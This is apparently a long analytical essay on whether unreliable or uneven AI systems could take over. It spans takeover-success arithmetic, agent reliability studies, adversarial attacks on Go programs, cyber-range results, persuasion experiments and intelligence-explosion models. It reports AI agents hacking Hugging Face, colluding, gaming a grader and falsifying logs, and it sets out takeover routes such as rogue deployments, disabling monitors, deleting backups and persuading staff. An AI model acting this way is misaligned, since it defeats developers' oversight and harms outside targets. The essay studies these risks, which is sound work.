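| System's success rate per step | Developers notice 1% of failures | Developers notice 10% of failures | Developers notice every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 37% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 85% | 37% |

Better monitoring greatly reduces the chances of success for a system that gets 95% of steps right. If developers notice one failed attempt in ten instead of one in a hundred, its chances fall from 37% to 6%. But if the next model gets 99% of steps right, its chances are 85% with the better monitoring. Even if developers noticed every failed attempt, that model's first attempt would succeed more than a third of the time.

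Nobody knows how many steps a takeover would involve, or what should count as a single step, so these figures can't be a forecast. They also assume that the system never gets a second try at a step. If it could detect each failure and retry once with the same 95% chance of success, both attempts at a step would fail only 0.25% of the time, and its chance of completing all 100 steps would rise from 0.6% to 78%. Only some steps allow this. A program that crashes can run again, but an administrator who has received one suspicious message will be more careful with the next.

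The assumption that mistakes are independent matters just as much. Suppose a system's mistakes all come from misreading the situation at the start, which it does in one attempt out of twenty. It is still right 95% of the time at any given step, but it now completes the whole plan 95% of the time, because its mistakes all fall in the same 5% of attempts.

Errors that recur in every attempt do protect developers. A system that can't do one of the 100 steps at all will fail on the 500th attempt for the same reason as on the first. Even if it did the other 99 perfectly, for an average success rate of 99% per step, it would have no chance of taking over. Developers therefore need to know how a system's failures are distributed, as well as how common they are, to judge how much its unreliability protects them.

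### Can an agent do the same thing twice?

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for an agent that operated a computer using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and tried each of a set of tasks ten times. The agent completed about 36% of the tasks on all ten tries, about 42% on only some, and about 22% on none.

Given these figures, the agent's failures must have been a mixture of bad luck, which another try can fix, and something closer to inability. If the tasks were equally difficult and errors were independent, the agent would need a success rate of about 90% per try to complete 36% of tasks ten times out of ten, and at that rate it would almost never fail the same task ten times in a row. A plan of ten steps picked at random from tasks like these would have a 92% chance of including at least one the agent couldn't manage in ten tries. An agent making its own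 plan would do better, provided it could tell which steps to avoid.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether agents can tell, along with several other aspects of reliability. The team includes both Kapoor and Narayanan, who defend the normal-technology view. They borrowed four dimensions from the way engineers assess aircraft and nuclear reactors:

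- consistency, meaning that repeated runs produce the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost
- robustness, meaning that the agent still works when a tool fails, data arrive in a different format or a user rephrases a request
- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how well it does
- safety, meaning that it rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does.

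The measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. The measure is designed to exclude how good the agent is, so an agent that always fails the same tasks and always completes the rest scores 1.

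The researchers used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

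Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, perhaps because more can go wrong on the open web than in a simulated booking system. Newer models broke fewer rules but were hardly more consistent. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more.

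Some of the details are less reassuring for developers. Most agents coped well with timeouts and other technical faults, which an intruder on a computer network would meet constantly. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, but an agent carrying out its own plan might not depend on anyone else's wording.

Agents were worse at predicting their own failures. Recent models are better calibrated, so tasks they rate at 80% confidence come closer to succeeding 80% of the time. But on GAIA, they were not noticeably better than older models at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to the ones they got wrong, and some of the newest were worse. On τ-bench, this ability had generally improved, although the agents were still badly overconfident. An agent like this would find it hard to choose the right moment for a takeover or to plan around its own weaknesses.

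One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers will keep building harder benchmarks. This reply works for benchmarks but is weaker for takeovers, because the steps of a given plan don't become harder as models improve unless developers also improve their defences. A model could remain unreliable on the latest benchmark while becoming very reliable at everything a particular break-in requires.

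The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. It measures whether agents work nearly every time, which is what customers need, but someone who wants to break into a computer may be satisfied with an agent that works one time in ten.

Inconsistency can also work against developers, because it makes their safety tests less informative. In a hacking test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If every run had the same chance of this, about 21%, a tester who ran the model once would have had about a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

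### How amateurs can beat a superhuman Go program

Benchmarks measure how a system performs when nobody is trying to make it fail, but a system attempting a takeover would face opponents. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, shows how much difference an opponent can make. Like AlphaZero, it learned mainly by playing against itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how the copy would respond in any position. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations before each move. KataGo needs to explore only about 64 to play better than any human.

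The attacker, though not a good Go player, wins because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker lets KataGo build such a ring, surrounds it, and captures it before KataGo responds to the danger. A human expert can copy the trick, and a beginner can easily be taught to defend against it. Yet as far as the researchers know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited the weakness. The same attack works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

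KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that the attack produces. This worked against the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One used another version of the ring attack and won 56% of its games against KataGo's network from May 2024, even when KataGo explored 65,536 continuations per move, about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play. Another exploited a different weakness, inducing the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at a lower search setting.

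Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. First, they put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an attacker trained to beat the previous version. The final version could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, still won 81% of games against it. The new attacker did worse when the defender searched further ahead. For the second defence, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, but it had the same weakness.

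The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so training doesn't penalise them. But defending against any particular attack was quick and easy. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, attacks were also harder to carry out against the December 2023 network, though its defences were still incomplete. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the experiments don't show how well later versions would do.

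This is somewhat encouraging for a laboratory worried about a superhuman system. The system might have a weakness that ordinary people could exploit in almost every attempt, just as KataGo lost to the original attacker almost every time. The research also suggests a way to find such weaknesses. Because a laboratory has copies of its own models, it could run them through millions of simulated break-ins and train another system to defeat the models.

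But the Go researchers had advantages that a laboratory might lack. Their simulation was perfect, because the rules of Go are the same in practice and in a real game, and losing did them no harm. A simulated break-in will reveal only the weaknesses that appear in the simulation, and the laboratory may not get a second chance if it has missed an important one. As with the chess engine Stockfish and its fortresses, a weakness also helps only if people can bring about the situations where it matters. Misjudging rings of stones is a disaster in Go because an opponent can make rings appear. The staff of a laboratory would have to steer a takeover attempt towards whatever the system was bad at.

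Laboratories also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and these monitors may have weaknesses too. If a laboratory trains a model with reinforcement learning while a monitor penalises bad behaviour, the training could reward whatever gets past the monitor. The programs trained to beat KataGo learned to win in much the same way, without understanding why their strategy worked. KataGo performs only one task, so this is an analogy, but Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

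### Harmful steps in a hopeless plan

Even if a laboratory's model had some weakness that would ruin any takeover, the model might still try. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that uneven skill is therefore a danger in its own right, because a model could succeed at harmful actions that were part of a plan with no plausible chance of working.

In most takeover scenarios, a rational system wants power as a means to some other goal and waits until it has a plausible chance of success. Taylor thinks language models could come to seek power even when it serves no other goal, and attributes this to two features of how developers make them. One is persona selection. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how post-training brings out an assistant from among the characters a model learned in pre-training, much as training on insecure code seems to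 bring out a villain. If the assistant turned out to be ambitious, the model might seek power because such a character would.

Reinforcement learning could also give a model the habit of gaining access and resources, even when they served no purpose, if gaining them helped with many training tasks. The game-playing agent that kept collecting keys long after it had enough is a simple example.

The model's skills would also have to be uneven in a particular way. Developers can teach a model to hack far more easily than they can teach it to judge whether breaking into a given server would bring it closer to running a company. The result could be a model that hacks very well but can't tell which targets are useful.

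Suppose a plan begins with two break-ins, each with a 90% chance of success, and ends with the staff agreeing to take orders from the model, which they will never do. There is an 81% chance that both break-ins succeed before the plan fails. By the earlier arithmetic, the developers would still count as perfectly safe, because the plan's chance of success is zero.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that failed attempts will serve as warnings and do little damage. It also weakens deterrence, because good security might discourage a rational system from attempting a takeover but not a system that can't tell a hopeless plan from a promising one. Taylor therefore expects a period of danger before rational systems become dangerous, and recommends paying more attention to option control, which means restricting what a system can do instead of relying on it to have safe goals. Passwords with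 narrow permissions and machines without internet access are ordinary examples. They would work against both competent and incompetent plans, so a laboratory that adopted them early would also be better prepared for more rational systems later.

Taylor supports the argument with three scenarios, not experiments, and the measurements of reliability are only indirect evidence about it. The overconfidence that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench is consistent with an agent attempting things it can't do. But calibration has improved, and if it continues to improve, the period of danger could be short. The tasks tested, booking flights and answering questions from the web, are also not much like judging a plan for seizing power. The argument applies only to general-purpose models, not to single-task programs like KataGo.

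Taylor mainly describes damage. A plan with no plausible chance of success won't leave the system with power that its developers can't take back, except by a fluke. The break-ins might expose private data or shut down a hospital's computers, but the laboratory could still disconnect the model and retrain it. Its staff would also have learned something about the model, though only after it had done harm.

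Damage is harder to distinguish from control if the harmful steps affect the laboratory's ability to recover. A model might delete the backups, disable the monitoring software and alter the code that trains its successor as part of an absurd larger scheme. The scheme would fail, but the laboratory could be left building models that it didn't intend and couldn't easily correct. If the changes were random, the developers would have lost control without the model gaining any. If they made the successor more like the original model, the successor might try again with the same goals and better judgement.

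## How far have skills in hacking and persuasion carried AI systems?

By the end of 2026, general-purpose models could break into a simulated company network without help and out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. If one dangerous skill is enough, as some argue, a system might use either of these to get whatever else it lacked. The main tests all used general-purpose models with strong particular skills, so the results are poor evidence about a program that can only hack or only persuade.

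### Hacking a simulated company

Testers measure hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers.

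AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. It also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three general-purpose OpenAI models did on it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

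| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

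GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even 78% is high for an attack with many steps, and it contrasts with the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents doing office-style tasks. One likely reason is that mistakes on Zero Energy have minor consequences. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its ranges before. A model that can do this can often retry a failed step, as long as nobody is trying to stop it.

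The network had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do to a well-built but unmonitored network from a favourable starting position.

The missing safeguards matter more for misuse than for misalignment. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore find it much harder than AISI did to get this kind of help. But the refusal rate doesn't measure whether a model would refrain from an attack of its own, so a laboratory worried about its own model can't rely on it.

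Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test in which the model averaged 100% on exercises in attacking simulated networks and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. On evading detection, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%. To keep control of a laboratory, a system would have to avoid detection for a long time. AISI's test had no defenders, so it did not require systems to avoid detection at all.

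Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI says a model can reach that threshold either by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems or, given only a high-level goal, by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. Zero Energy is closer to the second. The rest of the disagreement may be about how much protection a target needs to count as "hardened".

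None of these models is a hacking program in the sense that AlphaZero is a Go program. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this view, since it became much better at hacking without the security material. The view implies that the AI systems best at hacking will tend to have at least some of the planning ability that a single-skill system would lack.

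The Zero Energy result counts as unauthorised access on the scale from mere influence to irreversible power. The company was fictional, and the models did not have to keep control of its network while staff tried to take it back.

### Two incidents with real targets

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. That month, in a test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though AISI says no harm resulted.

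Both incidents involved general-purpose models, and neither gave the models lasting power over anybody. Some of the OpenAI agents later gained unauthorised administrator access to OpenAI's own computers, which is stronger evidence than any simulation could provide. But OpenAI could still investigate the agents and change how it tested them, and the agents had not taken over its decisions about what to build next. According to OpenAI, Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the agents managed it without the models that later solved Zero Energy.

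Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment, while security professionals have mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions and have not seen the attack as a new milestone in hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that it is primarily a security issue, though they don't think that controlling AI agents is a solved problem. The security professionals' explanation is a reason not to overrate the agents' skill, but it is less reassuring about whether AI systems could gain control over their developers, because a system only has to get past the precautions that its developer actually takes.

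Skill alone doesn't explain either incident, since nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. AISI later looked for the same tendency in simulations. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model made unsanctioned attacks on simulated open-source software projects in that share of runs. AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks target software that other people will build on. If a laboratory used such software to train its models, an attack could in principle affect a successor model, which would be a more serious form of control than access to one machine.

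### Persuading people in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. General-purpose AI models competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The models were reliably more persuasive, even though the human experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and earn bonuses of £1,000.

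The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but the experts still lost. They could tie with the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from producing a lot of information quickly, and we needn't suppose that it has found some secret weakness in human psychology.

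The AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This is better evidence of persuasive skill than a change in a survey answer, but many people are glad to give to a children's charity and would need a much better reason to give a stranger their employer's passwords.

Models can influence political views too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading general-purpose models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes another study, in which a chatbot discussed a US presidential election with voters for about six minutes and moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.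 Even people with strong party loyalties moved a little. The average shift was small, but considerably larger than a video advertisement or flyer usually produces.

Among the degrees of control, all these results count only as influence, because the people in the experiments could still change their minds.

### Could a model persuade a developer who is on guard?

Knowing that an argument comes from an AI may not do much to protect people from being persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. But those participants had no particular reason to distrust the AI. A developer who suspects that a model may be working against the laboratory may treat its clever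 argument for switching off a safeguard as a reason to keep the safeguard on.

A change of opinion also has to be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a developer is 5% confident that a monitoring program is unnecessary. An argument that raised this by 20 percentage points would leave the developer only 25% confident, and the program would stay on. These numbers are hypothetical, because the experiments measured opinions and donations, not confidence in a safety decision. Developers can also end the conversation, check the claims or ask a colleague, and they could lose their jobs over a bad decision.

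A model might not need to persuade any particular developer, though. If ten employees could each disable the monitor alone, and the model had an independent 20% chance with each, its chance of persuading at least one would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If two named employees both had to agree, the model's chance of success would be 0.2² = 4%. Only the laboratory's rules differ between the two cases, since the employees are equally good at resisting arguments in both. The calculation also favors the model, because it assumes that employees who refuse say nothing. In practice, the first suspicious employee could warn the other nine.

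The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another precaution. If an AI system wins arguments by producing more information than people can deal with, a laboratory could require any case for weakening a safeguard to be short, and give staff several days to examine it. Nobody has tested this on developers, but coached experts were competitive with the AI once it lost its advantages in speed and length.

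None of this helps much if the developer doesn't realise they are being persuaded. A model that summarises its own test results can make a problem sound minor without making any request. A developer may have no view on an obscure fault in a training run until they read the summary. If enough summaries led the staff to choose the wrong data or approve the wrong code, the model would influence its successors, and the staff would probably describe the decisions as their own.

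### From hacking computers to commanding armies

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) accepts that agents hacking companies is serious, but doubts that it is a step towards AI systems overthrowing governments by force. A system would have to want to do this, be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and find people careless enough to give it the power. It could then try to seize existing weapons, build its own, or convince soldiers and their leaders not to fight.

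Steckler was once a company commander in the US military, responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones and other equipment. AI agents could have disabled hardly any of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its ships, aircraft and tanks generally need people to operate them and have no connection to the internet. Even the drones it calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and somebody still has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

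The military would become vulnerable to an AI takeover only if it replaced much of this equipment with technology that doesn't exist yet. Steckler expects that to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. An AI system that built its own weapons would need factories, which it would have to build, seize or persuade people to run.

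These delays would also give people time to react. Steckler thinks the world would become more alert to AI risks while the physical obstacles remained. The events of summer 2026 somewhat support this, since people responded fiercely to incidents that did fairly little damage.

Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that it is unlikely to overcome all of them. The chances of overcoming each can't simply be multiplied, though, because success against one obstacle may make the others easier. A government that had already handed its intelligence analysis to AI, for example, might well hand over its drones too. If there were five independent obstacles, and a system had a 30% chance of getting past each, its chance of getting past them all would be about 0.2%. If getting past the first raised its chance at each of the others to 80%, the total would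 be about 12%. These figures are invented, and Steckler's examples of military inertia are a good reason to think the true chances are low for the next few years.

### Taking over the AI company first

Two months before Steckler's essay, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had described a route that leaves the armed forces until last. Cotra had helped to investigate the attack for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The route begins inside the AI company:

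1. Agents set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of themselves that keep running inside the company without its knowledge.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might find them.
3. The company trains more capable models, and the agents recruit these and try to make them serve the group's interests.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls its operations and the development of future AI.
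5. Governments and armed forces may by then depend entirely on the company's systems, which would make it possible to seize military power.

A rogue deployment would be a form of unauthorised access, and recruiting the next models would be a way of shaping successors. By the time the group ran the company's operations and research, it would control its developers without having needed any military hardware. Most of Steckler's objections apply only to the seizure of military power at the end.

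Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. Cotra also expected that within another six months, leading agents would be able to set up a rogue deployment. Even if they could, a laboratory might still prevent or discover it.

The best evidence for the route is how well the agents cooperated. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many were willing to fail their own tasks so the group could learn something. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), an agent that was running out of computing budget passed its accumulated work to a fresh agent with more resources, which then assigned jobs to others. The agents kept a joint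 project going for longer than any one of them lasted, although Drexler had expected collusion to be fragile among many systems that each acted briefly.

However, the agents were trying to fool the program that graded their test. This was specification gaming on a very large scale, and they didn't need to care what OpenAI would build next year to do it. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. Agents would need an aim that lasted beyond the test to follow the route through the company.

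AI systems would also have to get much better at hiding what they do. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained falsified records of an agent's actions, but these attempts were small and fairly obvious. The investigators found no agent that had rewritten its past logs, though they examined only one week of activity and couldn't rule out later success. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and could easily have done better if they had been trying to fool people. She may be right, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 52% for evasion suggests that hiding is still difficult even for a model that is excellent at breaking in.

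Steckler's soldiers affect whether the agents' control over the company would last. As long as the police and the army can operate without the company's AI, a government that discovered the takeover could send people to switch off the data centres. To keep control, the agents would have to stay hidden or make the consequences of switching them off too severe.

Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations* explains how turning off AI systems could become more harmful. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people may need AI to keep up with other people's AI systems when finding software flaws, detecting fraud and defending against drones. Steckler's examples are about replacing weapons, which is slow, but a government can take only weeks to start using a new program that repairs its software. An army could therefore keep all its crewed tanks and still depend on one company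 to keep its communications secure. It could easily capture that company's data centres, but it might hesitate to turn them off because its own communications would become less secure.

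## Could automated AI research turn narrow skill into general ability quickly?

In the route Cotra described, rogue agents wait for their company to train better models and then recruit them. A system that was good at AI research might not have to wait, because it might be able to train better models itself. Developers don't need to have a skill to build a machine that has it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which nobody on the team that built it could have done. Similarly, a system that wrote excellent training code and designed excellent experiments, but was poor at persuasion, planning and concealment, might still be able to train a successor that was good at all three.

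A system that could automate AI research would be jagged rather than narrow, with broad abilities that are much stronger in some areas than others. The systems that now help most with AI research are general-purpose models that are particularly strong at coding. A program that could only search for better network designs might also speed up research, but people would still decide which designs to use and what to train them for.

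If an AI system with uneven abilities could fix its own weaknesses, those weaknesses would protect developers only until the next model or the one after. How soon those models arrive depends on whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does most of the research.

### When a feedback loop speeds up and when it dies out

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research and the supply of chips stopped growing. Progress could then come only from better software, which includes training methods, data and network designs as well as code.

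In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the same chips can run two researchers. The easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling needs more papers. If it needs six, it takes three months, and if the one after needs 18, it takes four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so in reality some physical limit would have to stop it.

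The general version depends on one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. (It has nothing to do with the correlation r used earlier.) If S is the level of software and E the cumulative effort, S grows in proportion to Eʳ. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r). But each doubling of S also doubles the speed at which AI systems do research, so each doubling takes

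2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 150 days | 300 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 84 days | 99 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 73 days | 80 days |

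When r is above 1, progress accelerates, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. Even if r were 0.7, developers could have a difficult year, because software would improve about 32-fold in under ten months before the slowdown made much difference. Eth and Davidson think this improvement is roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined, and it would come when AI could already do all the research.

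A "doubling" here means the software produces as much extra research as running twice as many copies would. The formula doesn't specify how much better the system would be at anything else. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small improvements could matter enormously near the top of the human range, because Einstein's brain was much like other physicists' brains but he achieved far more. One reader objected that Einstein may have needed only a slight advantage over everyone else to make his discoveries first. If so, his record is evidence of how valuable a lead is, but not much evidence about sudden jumps in ability.

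### Estimating r when computing power is limited

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in a field's research effort with the improvement in its software. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. After allowing for improvements not counted in these figures, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities, Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software is between about 1 and 4.

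However, researchers made all these improvements while computing power was growing, and they used much of that power for experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between about 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both explosive and fading progress. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30–60%.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the problem with a standard formula from economics. Let L be the amount of AI labour and H the amount of hardware, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of progress is

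(½L^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. With ρ = −0.2 and H fixed at 1, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about ten times as fast. Even unlimited labour could not raise the speed beyond 32 times. With ρ = −0.5, the ceiling would be just 4 times. A modest disagreement about ρ therefore makes the difference between a dramatic acceleration and a fairly manageable one.

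Some past software gains may also have depended on growing hardware. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress could come from a handful of methods that help more at larger scales. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would never reach the scale where the next such method became worthwhile.

AI systems could partly make up for the shortage by running smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and finding bugs before they wasted time on the chips. Training time is another obstacle, since the largest models can take months to train. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided the laboratory uses some of its efficiency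 gains to shorten runs.

### Skills that need practice in the world

Even very fast AI research might produce a system that is good only at research. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed argued that automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence across every domain, because systems can't get good at most tasks without practising them.

Reed thinks current models are better at some tasks than others because of what they have had a chance to practise. Developers often add skills by building practice tasks that a computer can score. An engineer at Mechanize, a company that makes these tasks, may spend a week on one meant to correct a single failing in one model. Reed sees no reason why this work would become unnecessary once AI systems do the research.

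Code is text, and programmers have published vast amounts of it, so AI systems can learn coding from examples of the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but hardly any record of people doing the job. Claude, for instance, can write persuasively about strategy in the card game *Dominion* but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning more from each example would not solve the problem, since for many tasks the relevant examples don't exist.

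Simulation is the obvious substitute, but Reed has two objections to it. First, systems confined to a data centre would struggle to tell whether they were improving. On one coding benchmark, the software's human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted, and a simulated election would presumably be a much worse guide. Second, some information doesn't exist until people react. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until it goes on sale, so no simulator, however intelligent, could contain the answer.

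Reed illustrates this with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed spends weeks preparing a strategy for each game, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

The system might instead invent a way to learn quickly on the job, then learn everything else after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts this too, because choosing the best learning method would require testing it on a varied set of real problems. An isolated system would only get better at its own tests. This is the "Goodhart singularity" of the title, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Broad superintelligence would come only after AI had been used throughout the economy, which would be slow and expensive.

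The best reply distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go, but its training method worked for both games. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, published in September 2026, argues that an isolated system could develop a learning method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft* and awkward government software. The system would probably also have access to a few real-world tasks. If the method worked on all of these, it would be surprising if it failed everywhere else.

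The system would still need real examples to learn from, but perhaps not very many. If 1,000 people in a profession recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share their data, though Forethought expects competition to wear down their resistance and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is the sort of efficiency optimists have in mind. But before their first lesson, teenagers have spent well over a decade watching objects and people move.

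Forethought accepts that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion. Newly invented research methods lack the thousands of tutorials and worked examples that models used to learn the old ones. Once models are better than human experts, they will also have to create better training examples than people can supply. But Forethought argues that these shortages would lengthen each step by about the same proportion, so each step would still be shorter than the one before. For example, doublings that take 30, 21 and 15 days might instead take 45, 32 and 23.

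The argument works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. With r = 2, a handicap that grew by 41% at every doubling would cancel the acceleration. With r = 1.2, which is well within the range of the estimates, growth of 12% per doubling would be enough.

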